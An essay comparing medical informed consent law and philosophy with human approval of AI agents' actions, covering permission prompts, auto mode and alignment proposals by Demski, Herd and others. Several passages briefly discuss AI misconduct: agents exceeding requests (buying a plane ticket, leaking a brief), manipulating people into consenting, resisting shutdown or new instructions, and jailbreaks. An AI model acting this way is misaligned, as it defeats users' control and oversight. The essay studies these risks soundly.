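# How patient consent differs from human approval of superhuman AI actions

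## How medical consent works and what it means to approve an AI's action

Informed consent is a competent patient's voluntary permission for a medical intervention, given after hearing the material facts. It became the normal condition of treatment during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethic in which patients trusted the doctor to decide. It lets someone who knows little medicine authorise someone who knows a great deal. People who use AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, now do something that looks similar when they approve or refuse an action the agent proposes.

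In both settings, a more capable adviser proposes an action and usually carries it out, and an approver has to answer yes or no. The capability gap is the difference between what each can work out about the action and its consequences. In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues (2019) argued that medicine has long had to manage this imbalance, and that designers of technology could borrow informed consent from it "with some significant revision". The details of the two practices determine how much revision is needed and how much of the patient's protection would survive it.

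### What makes consent valid

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats the phrase as shorthand for consent from someone who is informed, free to choose and able to decide. Lawyers call the ability to decide "capacity". Doctors presume that adults have it, but small children lack it, and patients who have dementia or are sedated may lack it too. When a patient lacks capacity, someone else decides, or the doctor follows instructions the patient wrote earlier.

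Being informed has two parts: disclosure, which is what the doctor tells the patient, and understanding, which is what the patient takes in. A doctor who delivers a prognosis in Latin has disclosed the facts, but a patient who does not know Latin is still uninformed. Philosophers disagree about whether a patient who gets a good explanation but misunderstands it has given valid consent. Those who base consent on autonomy tend to require actual understanding, while others hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, since the doctor has then met her obligation. Some would accept the consent of a patient who knows she has not understood and prefers to go ahead anyway. That position would matter a good deal if no human approver could understand a superhuman AI's reasons.

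Consent also has to be voluntary. Most philosophers define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or ought to be, unless she agrees. Medical ethics is stricter in practice, and even a threat of slight pain invalidates consent. But a patient whose illness leaves death as the only alternative can still freely agree to take an unpleasant drug.

Finally, the patient must authorise the particular intervention. They may do this by signing a form or, for a blood test, by holding out an arm, which counts as implied consent. Burton and colleagues point out that the signed form only documents a conversation. Patients can change their minds at any point before or during the procedure.

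### From what doctors usually tell to what patients want to know

The law required doctors to get a patient's permission long before it required them to inform the patient. A surgeon who operated without any permission committed a battery, an unlawful touching, and American courts trace the right behind that rule to a 1914 New York judgment, *Schloendorff*. A patient who had agreed to an operation without knowing its dangers had a weaker complaint. Katz and Holder, in *Informed Consent*, date the doctrine that addressed such complaints to 1957 and describe it as judges' "groping efforts" to work out what doctors owe their patients.

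The California Court of Appeal was still working out what consent required in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957). Martin Salgo, aged 55, had cramping legs and a suspected blockage in his aorta. To find it, doctors put him under anaesthetic, injected a contrast liquid into the artery and took X-rays. He woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. The doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. The court wrote that a doctor must not withhold facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent", or play down known dangers to get that consent. In the same passage, it gave doctors discretion over how to discuss risk, because a complete list might frighten an anxious patient away from a fairly safe operation. It wanted juries to be told about both this discretion and "the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent", but left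 them to work out how the two fit together. The court reversed the $213,355 judgment for Salgo's side because of faulty jury instructions on a separate point.

Most American courts that considered the duty to disclose required doctors to tell patients only what doctors customarily told them. The D.C. Circuit rejected that rule in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, proposed a laminectomy, the removal of the rear arch of a vertebra, and told Canterbury's mother that it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis follows about one per cent of laminectomies, even without a fall. He thought it was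 bad practice to tell patients this because they might refuse surgery they needed.

The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure. Even if one existed, they reasoned, letting it set the duty would give the patient's decision to the profession. They based the duty on the patient's need for information instead. A doctor must disclose a risk if it is material, meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it when deciding whether to go ahead. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. Doctors can usually leave out remote risks, but they may have to disclose even a very small chance of death or serious disablement.

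British law took longer. Under *Sidaway*, a 1985 House of Lords decision, a doctor could generally leave a risk unmentioned if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. English courts had gradually moved away from this rule, but Scottish judges still applied it to Nadine Montgomery, whose appeal led to the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk because grave injury to the baby was much rarer. About 0.2 per cent of these emergencies damage the nerves of the arm, and under 0.1 per cent cut off the baby's oxygen for long enough to cause cerebral palsy or death. McLellan also expected that women who heard of the risk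 would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interest. The baby's shoulders stuck, delivery took another twelve minutes, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

The Supreme Court adopted the American test and added to it. A risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it, even if a reasonable person would not. The judges refused to reduce materiality to percentages. They said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures. McLellan had expected the facts to change her patients' answers, and this counted against her because it showed that she knew the facts mattered.

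The test rests on a division of labour between doctor and patient. Working out what could go wrong in an operation takes medical skill, and the UK Supreme Court left it to doctors. Deciding which risks to run also depends on what the patient values, so that decision belongs to the patient. She still depends on the doctor's knowledge and candour. The D.C. Circuit conceded that ordinarily only the doctor can identify the dangers, and that at trial other doctors usually have to explain them to the jury.

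### How people approve what AI agents do

Unlike a program that only answers questions, an AI agent takes actions. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree. They consider a system more of an agent the better it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". In one of their examples, an agent asked for help with a chocolate cake works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered. In another, a user asks for supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that the agent has bought a plane ticket to Japan.

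If the AI had asked for approval before the purchase, the user would have caught the mistake. Shavit and colleagues recommend asking wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. But they warn that the user needs enough context to understand what the action implies, and that a user who faces many requests has to answer each one quickly.

Approval now usually takes one of three forms, all available in Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. One is the permission prompt, which covers a single action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent requests permission to run a project's automated tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that kind, approve it and switch to a mode with fewer questions, or refuse. A user who refuses can give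 a reason, which the agent takes into account as it continues working.

Plan approval covers a whole course of action. The agent first reads files and explores, normally without editing anything, then presents a written plan. The user can send the plan back, rewrite it in a text editor, approve it but still review each edit, or approve it and let the agent carry it out.

Users can write standing rules in advance that allow a type of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask. A prohibition always overrides a permission. Choosing "stop asking" on a prompt can also create a rule, so that one approval covers later sessions on the same project. This resembles general consent in medicine, where one permission covers a class of routine interventions. However, a rule covers only what its author described. Anthropic warns that a ban on the command for sending code to a shared server will miss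 the same command if it is worded slightly differently.

Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. By November 2026, Anthropic had made this the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, while warning that it does not guarantee safety. A user in auto mode has approved the mode, and perhaps a plan, but sees few of the individual actions before they happen.

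### An operation and a programming task, side by side

Suppose a patient like Canterbury sees a surgeon who follows the modern rules, and a programmer asks Claude Code to add online cancellation to a booking website.

| | The operation | The programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The patient brings a complaint. | The programmer sets a goal. |
| Who investigates | The surgeon orders X-rays and a dye study of the spine. | The agent reads the website's code. |
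| Who proposes | The surgeon recommends a laminectomy. | The agent writes a plan. |
| What the approver learns | The purpose, the one per cent risk of paralysis, the alternatives, and the outlook without surgery. | The planned changes, then a description and the exact text of each command that needs approval. |
| When | In conversation, before the day of surgery if possible. | Before the work starts, and again at each prompt. |
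| Who decides | The patient. | The programmer. |
| Who handles surprises | The surgeon, while the patient is unconscious. | The programmer, if the agent stops to ask; otherwise the agent, under standing rules or the reviewing model. |

Surprises are common in surgery. When Spence opened Canterbury's back, he found a swollen spinal cord and enlarged its outer covering to relieve the pressure. Salgo's doctors studied the first X-rays while the films were still wet and gave him a second injection as he slept. A programmer is better placed than a patient on this point, because an AI can usually pause its work on software to ask a question, whereas a surgeon cannot leave a wound open to wait for an answer.

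Anthropic's example of an approval prompt describes what the agent is about to do but, unlike medical disclosure, omits the risks and alternatives. A competent programmer can work out both from experience, much as a surgeon could when listening to a colleague's proposal. The capability gap between programmer and agent is small in this case, or even in the programmer's favour.

A superhuman AI is a system that outperforms the best human experts at a given task. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was superhuman at chess and could do nothing else. OpenAI's charter describes a broader kind of system, artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system superior to the best experts at every task would be broader still. This breadth affects whether the division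 of labour in *Montgomery*, where the doctor identifies the risks and the patient weighs them, still makes sense. An AI that is superior only at surgery can take the surgeon's role and leave the weighing to the patient. An AI superior at everything might also predict better than the patient which choice she would later be glad of, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already raises for medical algorithms. Her claim to decide would then have to rest on something other than knowing best which choice is right for her.

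### Five protections and five differences

Informed consent is meant to secure five protections, including permission before action, disclosure of material facts, and freedom to refuse or withdraw. The doctor needs the patient's permission before starting, except in an emergency when nobody entitled to decide can answer. Under the test in *Montgomery*, the doctor must also tell her what she would want to know in order to choose. If she refuses or withdraws, the doctor must respect her decision even if it seems foolish, and may recommend a treatment but not pressure her to accept it.

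Fourth, patients need time to deliberate. Opponents of the *Montgomery* rule objected that consultations are too short for such conversations, and the UK Supreme Court replied that the law has to make even hurried doctors pause. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the GMC, which regulates British doctors, also calls for giving patients "time and support" to understand.

The fifth is redress when the adviser fails. *A reasonable patient* (Gilmartin, 2015) reports that Montgomery's case ended in an award of £5.25 million. But under *Canterbury*, a patient can recover damages for an undisclosed risk only if the risk occurred and caused harm, and a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment.

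Medical consent and approval of an AI's action differ in five ways that could weaken or strengthen these protections. A surgeon knows more than the patient but about as much as other surgeons, whereas a superhuman AI may know more than anyone who could explain its proposal. Patients rarely face major operations, while an agent can ask for approval many times in one sitting and act faster than anyone can read. Doctors may earn money from the treatment they recommend, and AI companies from the use of their agents, but an AI system may also be pursuing something other than what the approver wants. A doctor is licensed and can be sued for bad advice, but Burton and colleagues note that there is rarely a professional with comparable duties between a user and a device. A patient in doubt can ask another doctor, while someone approving a superhuman AI's action may only be able to consult another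 AI, perhaps one with similar training.

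## The case for AI that acts only on informed consent

The most direct way to apply informed consent to AI is to build the requirement into the system itself. In *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski imagined a household robot that does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants an action and understands the consequences. A doctor can operate without informed consent and face a court afterwards, whereas this robot would not act until it was confident it had consent.

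A newly unboxed robot sits and watches. Even watching needs consent, which the robot presumes only because the packaging carries prominent warnings. It then waits until it is confident that the owner has read the instruction booklet. The booklet recommends that she first agree to discuss what her commands mean, because otherwise the robot may not ask her clarifying questions or warn her about consequences, and will often do nothing and not explain why. If she also invites it to discuss how they might work together, it will ask about her likes and difficulties, but it will not try to draw out private matters, because she has not agreed to that.

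### What the rule is meant to prevent

Demski offered the robot as an alternative to value learning, in which an AI works out what people value and then tries to bring it about. One danger he had in mind is that an AI might grant a wish too literally. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a lawyer who tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for comments. The assistant doesn't recognize that only the in-house team should see it, and confidential material gets out. Under Demski's rule, the assistant would have had to make sure the lawyer knew who would receive the brief.

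The other danger is that an AI might satisfy people's preferences by changing them. Demski answers that manipulation usually involves fooling someone, and that a person the AI has fooled does not understand what she is agreeing to.

Demski also gave a reason that applies even when the AI is right. Suppose a golem hates every moment of its life but believes it loves living. An AI that had correctly worked out the golem's real preference might conclude that it should kill the golem. Demski's robot could talk to the golem about what it wants, but would not try to convince it that it wants to die. Similarly, a doctor who is right about a competent patient's interests still does not have permission to treat the patient if the patient refuses.

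### Why consent need not be spoken

Demski thought that if the robot knows its owner likes cream in her coffee, it should add the cream without asking. He called requiring explicit consent "so impractical as to border on meaninglessness", because the owner would have to approve each movement of the robot's arm.

The robot infers consent, and it must be more confident when the action is more important. In practice, it will have to ask before doing anything serious. Even a spoken yes is not always enough, because someone who agrees under duress has not consented.

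In a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano started from an AI that safely consults its user and proposed a copy that consults her only occasionally and otherwise predicts what she would have said. The debate appears under *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Christiano argued that if the predictions are accurate, the copy is no more dangerous than the original, and it does not need a person for every long-term decision. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get predictions that good. He thought it would be much easier to build a cautious AI that reports the large effects it expects and lets people check them. He also feared that a powerful search for plans that people would approve might find one they would approve by mistake.

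Medicine supports Yudkowsky in principle, because even implied consent depends on something the patient has done, such as holding out an arm. A surgeon who only predicts that a patient would sign the form has learned nothing new from her, and no court would call the prediction consent.

### Which consequences the owner has to understand

Demski defined informed consent as the person wanting X and understanding the consequences of the AI doing X, where X is roughly a probability distribution over the plans the AI might carry out. When the owner sends the robot out for bananas, she does not know which route it will take, but she has a rough idea of how such errands go, and her consent covers the plans that fit that idea.

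Every errand also has consequences that the robot's owner cannot foresee. Small disturbances of the air alter later weather, so the robot's walk to the shop will change which hurricanes form and which cities they destroy. Demski thought that the owner could still give informed consent to the errand. But if the robot walked in just the right way to set off a series of hurricanes and, through them, an economic collapse, it would need her separate consent to that, because such a walk would foreseeably make the world much worse, whereas an ordinary one only replaces some disasters with others.

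This resembles the *Montgomery* test of which risks are material, but that test is harder to apply to a superhuman AI, because the more consequences an AI can foresee, the more it may have to explain. For example, if a robot knew which cities each route would spare, it could hardly treat the choice of route as a minor detail that needs no explanation.

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes something close to Demski's robot. At one level of the hierarchy, the AI keeps a model of what its users expect to happen, compares it with its own forecast and reports any gap. The entry also warns that if the AI is almost always right and occasionally very wrong, its users may stop checking properly.

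### Checking instructions, and checking consent

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, has a less demanding proposal that he calls "do what I mean and check". The AI would act like a good employee. An employee asked to set up a European division presents possible plans before committing money, because each plan would close off different options. The employee also asks before clearing the boss's calendar, even if the boss obviously needs a holiday. Herd's AI has to confirm what its user meant and can forecast the results of a major request before starting, but the user does not have to understand every consequence that matters.

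The computer scientist Munindar Singh set stricter conditions for consent in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), borrowing three standards of validity from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The objective standard requires the person to communicate consent without coercion. The subjective standard requires her to be mentally fit, pay attention, intend to consent, and hold true beliefs that include the relevant facts. The practical standard requires that the consent meet any legal conditions, such as a minimum age, and that the party receiving it neither dominate nor mislead her.

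Most of this would be familiar to a doctor, but here an AI agent applies it, and does so before acting. Singh observes that writing on consent is mostly about judging it afterwards, as a court does when something has gone wrong, while an AI agent has to decide beforehand whether the consent it has is good enough. He also criticises the usual practice in computing of displaying terms and collecting a click. People accept such terms because they are complicated and not open to negotiation. An AI that applied Singh's criteria would have to treat many of those clicks as invalid.

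### The robot still has to know what its owner thinks

Demski conceded that his proposal faces nearly all the conceptual difficulties of value learning, and perhaps more. The robot must infer its owner's beliefs to tell whether she is informed, and her wishes to tell whether she consents. People contradict themselves and act against their own plans, so the robot also needs some way to decide which words or actions reveal a person's real wishes, which is the hard part of learning human values.

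He replied that consent can serve as a backstop in case value learning fails. An AI with a mistaken idea of what is good for its owner would still have to get her agreement before acting on it. A separate consent rule would add nothing if value learning worked perfectly, because the AI would already respect people's autonomy as much as they valued it, but nobody can count on that. One participant in the discussion of Demski's essay added that a workable notion of informed consent should be easier to learn than all of human values.

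That is a good argument for having the rule, but it is weaker if the two safeguards can fail together. If the robot uses the same faulty model of its owner to decide what is good for her and to infer that she has agreed, one error can defeat both. Asking her gives the robot evidence from outside its model. So explicit questions are more valuable than the coffee example suggests, at least where a mistake would be serious.

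Some consequences may be impossible to explain. Demski noted that people help animals and small children without their consent because they cannot give it, and wondered whether adults are also unable to consent to some of what an advanced AI might do. Vincent Conitzer has argued that people cannot meaningfully approve what a superhuman AI does. If that is right, Demski's robot would have to either do nothing or act on some principle other than consent.

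### Withdrawal, authority and other people

Herd later set out four weaknesses of his own approach. The first, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), concerns the freedom to withdraw. An AI whose strongest goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist a new one. If it is told to stop while fetching coffee, for example, it can't deliver the coffee. Developers could train it to care most about the next instruction instead, but it would then have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't receive instructions after shutting down. Herd's remedy, which he admits feels like a clumsy hack, is to rank the AI's goals: shut down when told to, then stay open to new instructions, then do the current task.

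A second weakness is that the AI must know whose instructions count. It needs a way to recognise impostors, settle disagreements within a group and handle the death of the person in charge. Hospitals have rules about who may decide for an unconscious patient, but they do not face users who can "jailbreak" the adviser by wording a request so that the AI ignores its restrictions.

Herd's third problem is that the people giving instructions may be foolish or malicious. Informed consent does little about this, because a person can fully understand a harmful plan and still want it. A patient mostly risks her own body, whereas an agent's user can put other people at risk. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, gives the example of a customer service agent, where no single customer's wishes must determine what the agent is allowed to do.

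The obvious fix is to require consent from everyone affected. Singh leans towards this, suggesting that an agent that posts a group photograph for its user should have her friends' agreement as well. But Demski could not see how an AI would ever get everyone's consent for actions with wide effects. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that AI systems that follow moral rules, including rules based on consent, could also pose safety risks of their own. One worry is that such a system might object to people having children, since nobody can consent to being born.

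The last problem on Herd's list is that developers train AI systems towards several goals at once, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A system that remembers its own reasoning about how those goals fit together could change what it is trying to do. Herd still thinks training AI to follow instructions may be the best realistic option, mainly because developers are likely to try it anyway. He hopes people could use such an AI to work out how to give later systems good values.

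### Telling information from manipulation

Informed consent requires the adviser to change the approver's mind, at least by adding facts. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone can state in principle which changes are acceptable. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from the fact that people's goals are unsettled and easy to influence. Even a true statement can change what someone wants, and people tend to call such influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

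Byrnes thinks the everyday distinction depends on seeing free will as a cause that has no cause itself. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the act seems to come from Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. But an AI that could predict people very well would see all their decisions as products of their circumstances, including whatever it had just told them. Byrnes expects the distinction to stop influencing such an AI.

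One possible solution is to build an AI that gives people facts without caring what they conclude. Byrnes rejects this because explaining something new and counterintuitive means noticing where the listener is confused and trying to clear up the confusion. Similarly, a surgeon who did not care whether the patient understood would be bad at obtaining informed consent.

In *Consent across power differentials* (2024), Ramana Kumar compares the more powerful party to a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. Whatever the babysitter arranges shapes the child's choice. Kumar concludes that a much more powerful party can manipulate any sign of another's wishes, even inadvertently. If he is right, an AI could satisfy Demski's rule by producing the consent it needs, without meaning any harm.

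A partial reply is that some cases are clear even if others are hard. Telling someone a falsehood so that she acts on it is deception, whatever the truth about free will. Courts decided, without a complete theory of manipulation, that doctors must not play down known dangers. Developers can write similar norms for AI. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* would let an AI mention biases that might affect anyone in the user's position, or ask whether she should be making a major decision quickly and alone, while still focusing on her question.

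Herd, replying to Byrnes, proposed that users tell the AI not to influence them in ways they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so that they could decide. Another commenter objected that an AI with its own goal could make sure that nobody asked the awkward question, or that the honest answer sounded harmless. Herd answered that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would not look for ways round it. That may be true, but it makes the protection depend on the AI's motives, and a backstop is supposed to help when those are wrong.

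Demski prefers to ask whether a change of mind is "legitimate". Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not accept that way of changing what they want. Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* proposes applying this idea to training. An AI would anticipate how people will later correct it and act on those corrections now, but would give no weight to approval it could get only by manipulating them. Demski grants that legitimacy may be as complicated as human values, and that an AI that had learned to avoid many but not all kinds of manipulation could still cause a catastrophe.

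## The case that consent rests on authority over one's own body

Demski's robot needs its owner's consent, but he assumes that she is the right person to give it. If her authority comes from knowing best what is good for her, she loses it once an AI knows better. An older view avoids this difficulty by holding that the decision about an operation belongs to the patient because the body is hers, and it remains hers even when she chooses badly.

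### The operation Mary Schloendorff refused

The classic statement of this view is in the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. A doctor found a lump, and a visiting surgeon advised an operation. By her account, she agreed only to an examination under ether, said that there must be no operation, and repeated this to a nurse and to the doctor who gave her the gas. While she was unconscious, the surgeon removed a tumour. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers. The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her story, but the trial judge had ruled against her without letting the jury decide, so the appeal court had to assume it was true.

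Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the wrong the patient described was trespass, not just negligence. He reasoned that every sane adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", so a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Cardozo did not ask whether she had needed the operation. He made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon cannot wait for consent. The LSU Law Center points out that he required only consent, not the informed consent that later law requires.

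Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and Cardozo held that surgeons were independent professionals who were responsible for their own wrongs. He also did not think that a nurse who heard a nervous patient's protests at midnight should have suspected that an eminent surgeon planned to ignore them.

### Consent as giving up a claim

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a more exact account of such a right in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). Each person has a claim against everyone else not to be touched, hit or cut. When she consents to someone doing one of these things, she gives up that claim against him. He then has what Thomson calls a privilege, which means he no longer wrongs her by doing it. Schloendorff gave up her claim against being examined but kept her claim against being cut open.

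Someone can infringe a claim of this kind without doing any harm. Thomson imagines that she is bored in a library and kisses a young man she doesn't know on the back of the neck. He is unhurt, but she has infringed his claim. Similarly, a person who sued for trespass under early English law did not have to prove any damage.

Thomson calls the body a person's "First Property" and possessions such as houses and typewriters "Second Property". Rights over possessions are worth little without rights over the body. If a man had no claim against physical attack, anyone who wanted his shoes could wring his neck until he handed them over.

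She traces these claims partly to the fact that people's interests diverge. Hypothetical creatures like bees, for whom nothing is good for one unless it is good for the hive, would have no claims against each other. A surgeon could save five patients by cutting up one healthy young man for his organs, but the young man's interest in staying alive is separate from the group's, so he has a claim that the surgeon not do it.

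Ownership is an imperfect model of a person's authority over their own body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that trespass on property is not usually a matter of degree, whereas touching some parts of a person's body without consent is much worse than touching others. It also questions whether ownership can explain why doctors have to inform patients, because property rights seldom require anyone to provide information.

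Thomson has a partial answer to the second objection. She holds that consent given in ignorance fails only if the person who receives it is at fault for the ignorance. A surgeon who hides a risk of paralysis is at fault, so the patient's consent gives him no permission to operate. But if he explains the risk honestly and the patient cannot follow him, he is not at fault and the consent is valid. Under this rule, a superhuman AI would only have to be honest to get valid consent, even if no human could follow its reasons, which is a much weaker requirement than Demski wanted.

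### Refusing treatment for a bad reason

People who agree that doctors need consent can still disagree about why, and their disagreement matters most when a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment for a reason that others find foolish. Mental Health Law Online's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015) covers an English case in which a woman whom the court called C needed dialysis after a suicide attempt. Dialysis would probably save her life, with a growing chance that she would depend on it permanently, and without it she would almost certainly die, but she refused it. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The "socialite" who rejected life saving treatment* (2015), the hospital argued that the refusal itself showed a state of mind that left her unable to decide. The judge disagreed and allowed her to refuse, however irrational her decision seemed to others. University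 Hospital Southampton's *Unwise decisions* draws the lesson for staff that their wish for a good outcome must not override evidence that a patient has capacity.

This result is awkward for anyone who values consent only because it protects patients' welfare. Patients usually know their own good better than doctors do, and a general rule of consent protects them from overconfident doctors. But some refusals look like mistakes to everyone, including the patient herself after she changes her mind. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that doctors are bad at identifying those refusals, but this reply would not apply to an AI that could identify them reliably.

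Autonomy, or self-government, gives C's refusal more support. Faden and Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, which the patient must give intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. A patient who makes an informed refusal withholds authorisation under the same conditions. None of these conditions requires a good reason, so C's refusal counts as long as she understood the decision and it was her own.

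A refusal based on a mistake is a harder case for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts, when there is no time to correct his misunderstanding. His decision is uninformed, so it is not autonomous. Some philosophers have concluded from similar cases that doctors may treat such a patient anyway, but medical practice still forbids them to physically restrain him to do so.

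Authority over the body better explains why doctors respect a patient's refusal even when it rests on a mistake. The patient starts with a claim against being cut, and refusing does not give it up, even if he refuses by mistake. His refusal therefore doesn't have to be informed, though his consent may have to be.

Even so, the body may not be the whole explanation. Thomson imagines David, who is in a coma with a crushed leg and will die unless someone amputates it. She thinks he still has a claim against the amputation, but that the claim has no force against going ahead, because the operation is good for him on balance. If he were conscious, the surgeon would have to ask him. But dialysis might also have been good for C on balance, so her claim against it must get its strength from something else. The obvious candidate is her refusal, and it is hard to explain why that matters so much without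 something like autonomy.

### What an approver has the authority to approve

Faden and Beauchamp describe authorising as using "whatever right, power, or control" one has to give someone else the right to act, while taking on some responsibility for what follows. They reserve "informed consent" for medicine and research, but accept that people also authorise household repairs or hire agents. On their description, nobody can authorise an action that she has no right, power or control to permit. An approver's authority over an AI's action therefore depends on what the action affects.

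If an AI proposes to change the dose that an insulin pump delivers to the approver, she is in much the same position as a patient. She can refuse for a bad reason or for no reason, and the AI would wrong her by going ahead even if the new dose were better. Thomson observes that stroking a coat sleeve counts as stroking a person only when the person's arm is inside it. Similarly, changing the dose from a pump connected to the approver's body is acting on her, not just on the pump.

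A patient's stored glucose readings are more like a possession than a part of her body. She may have strong rights over them, but she can live without them, unlike her body. Personal data also often concerns other people. A genetic test, for example, reveals facts about the relatives of the person tested. And consent does not always protect data well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main risk is a security breach. Few patients could judge that risk, so legal and technical safeguards might protect them better than a consent form.

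The programmer who approves changes to a booking website, by contrast, gets her authority from her job, because the website belongs to her employer. Thomson distinguishes between telling someone that he may eat your salad, which gives him permission, and telling him to dispose of it as he likes, which also gives him a power to decide who gets it. The website's owners have given their managers powers of the second sort. The managers have passed some of these on to the programmer to use for the company's purposes, and can take them back. If she rejects a sound security fix because she dislikes the agent's tone, her manager can overrule her without wronging her, whereas nobody could overrule C.

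Whether a delegated approval counts depends on the organisation's rules as well as on what the approver understands. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old, Carol, who decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her injured twin. The legal age of consent to surgery in her state is 21, so her authorisation is autonomous but legally ineffective. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a patient's signature is valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. Both kinds of mismatch can occur in companies that use AI agents. An engineer may fully understand a change to the payment system but lack the authority to approve it, and a director who has that authority may approve it without reading it.

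An employer also cannot delegate rights it does not have. It can let an agent rewrite its website, but it cannot waive its customers' claims to keep their payment details private.

### Actions that affect millions of people

Suppose an AI asks a health official to approve the release of engineered mosquitoes that would wipe out a malaria-carrying species across a whole region. Or suppose an investment fund's AI asks a manager to approve purchases large enough to raise the price of bread in several countries. Neither the official nor the manager owns what the action would change, and neither can waive anyone else's claims. Thomson points out that if she tells a would-be assassin that, for her part, he is free to kill the President, she has given up at most a claim of her own, and the President still has his.

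An approver can also infringe people's claims while acting in good faith. In another of Thomson's examples, a man comes home and flips his light switch, and an unforeseeable series of coincidences causes a flash of electricity that burns his neighbour. Thomson holds that the man is not to blame but has still infringed his neighbour's claim not to be harmed. The official could likewise infringe the claims of everyone in a region without being to blame.

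Someone with a very strict view of self-ownership might say that the mosquito release needs everyone's permission, so a single refusal should stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* explains why few people accept this view. If people had full control over their bodies, even a tiny amount of pollution that fell on them without their consent would wrong them. Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* argues that people cannot plausibly have the same protection against every infringement, because too much would then be impermissible. The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack replies that a good theory of self-ownership leaves people some "elbow room", so that they can get on with their lives despite minor effects on others. However, anyone who allows this has to decide how much protection to give up in exchange for freedom, and may need some value other than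 ownership to do so. People in a dispute about mosquitoes are likely to disagree about how much protection to give up.

Refusals also differ in how they affect other people. When C refuses dialysis, other patients can still have it. But removing a region's mosquitoes affects every resident, including those who object. If one resident's refusal stops the release, it also decides the matter for neighbours who want protection from malaria. She would then be deciding what happens to their bodies as well as her own, which authority over her own body does not entitle her to do.

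A strict libertarian could answer that the neighbours have a claim against being harmed but no claim to be rescued from a disease. That answer is consistent, but it nearly always preserves the status quo, however bad, because in a population of millions someone will almost always object.

It does not follow that the larger number should always win. If the five patients who need organs and the healthy young man voted on whether to kill him for his organs, the patients would win five to one, but the surgeon would still have no right to do it.

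### Substitutes for everyone's consent

When a patient cannot decide, a proxy can consent for her, guided by what she would have wanted or by what is good for her. Judges give proxies less freedom than they give patients. An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion, but courts have often ordered transfusions for children whose parents refused on religious grounds. A proxy for a whole region would represent people who mostly can speak for themselves and who want different things, so she would have to choose between their wishes, which is a politician's role. Proxies make more sense for people who cannot take part, such as young children and future generations.

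Another possibility is to ask what everyone would have agreed to beforehand. Thomson tests this by asking whether a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five men working on one track and towards a sixth working alone on another. If the six draw lots for their places each morning, they would all agree before the draw to having the trolley turned, because that cuts each man's risk of dying in such an accident from five in six to one in six. By noon, the man working alone knows where he is and would no longer agree. If some of the men, whom Thomson calls Beam Fitters, always worked alone, they would object from the start.

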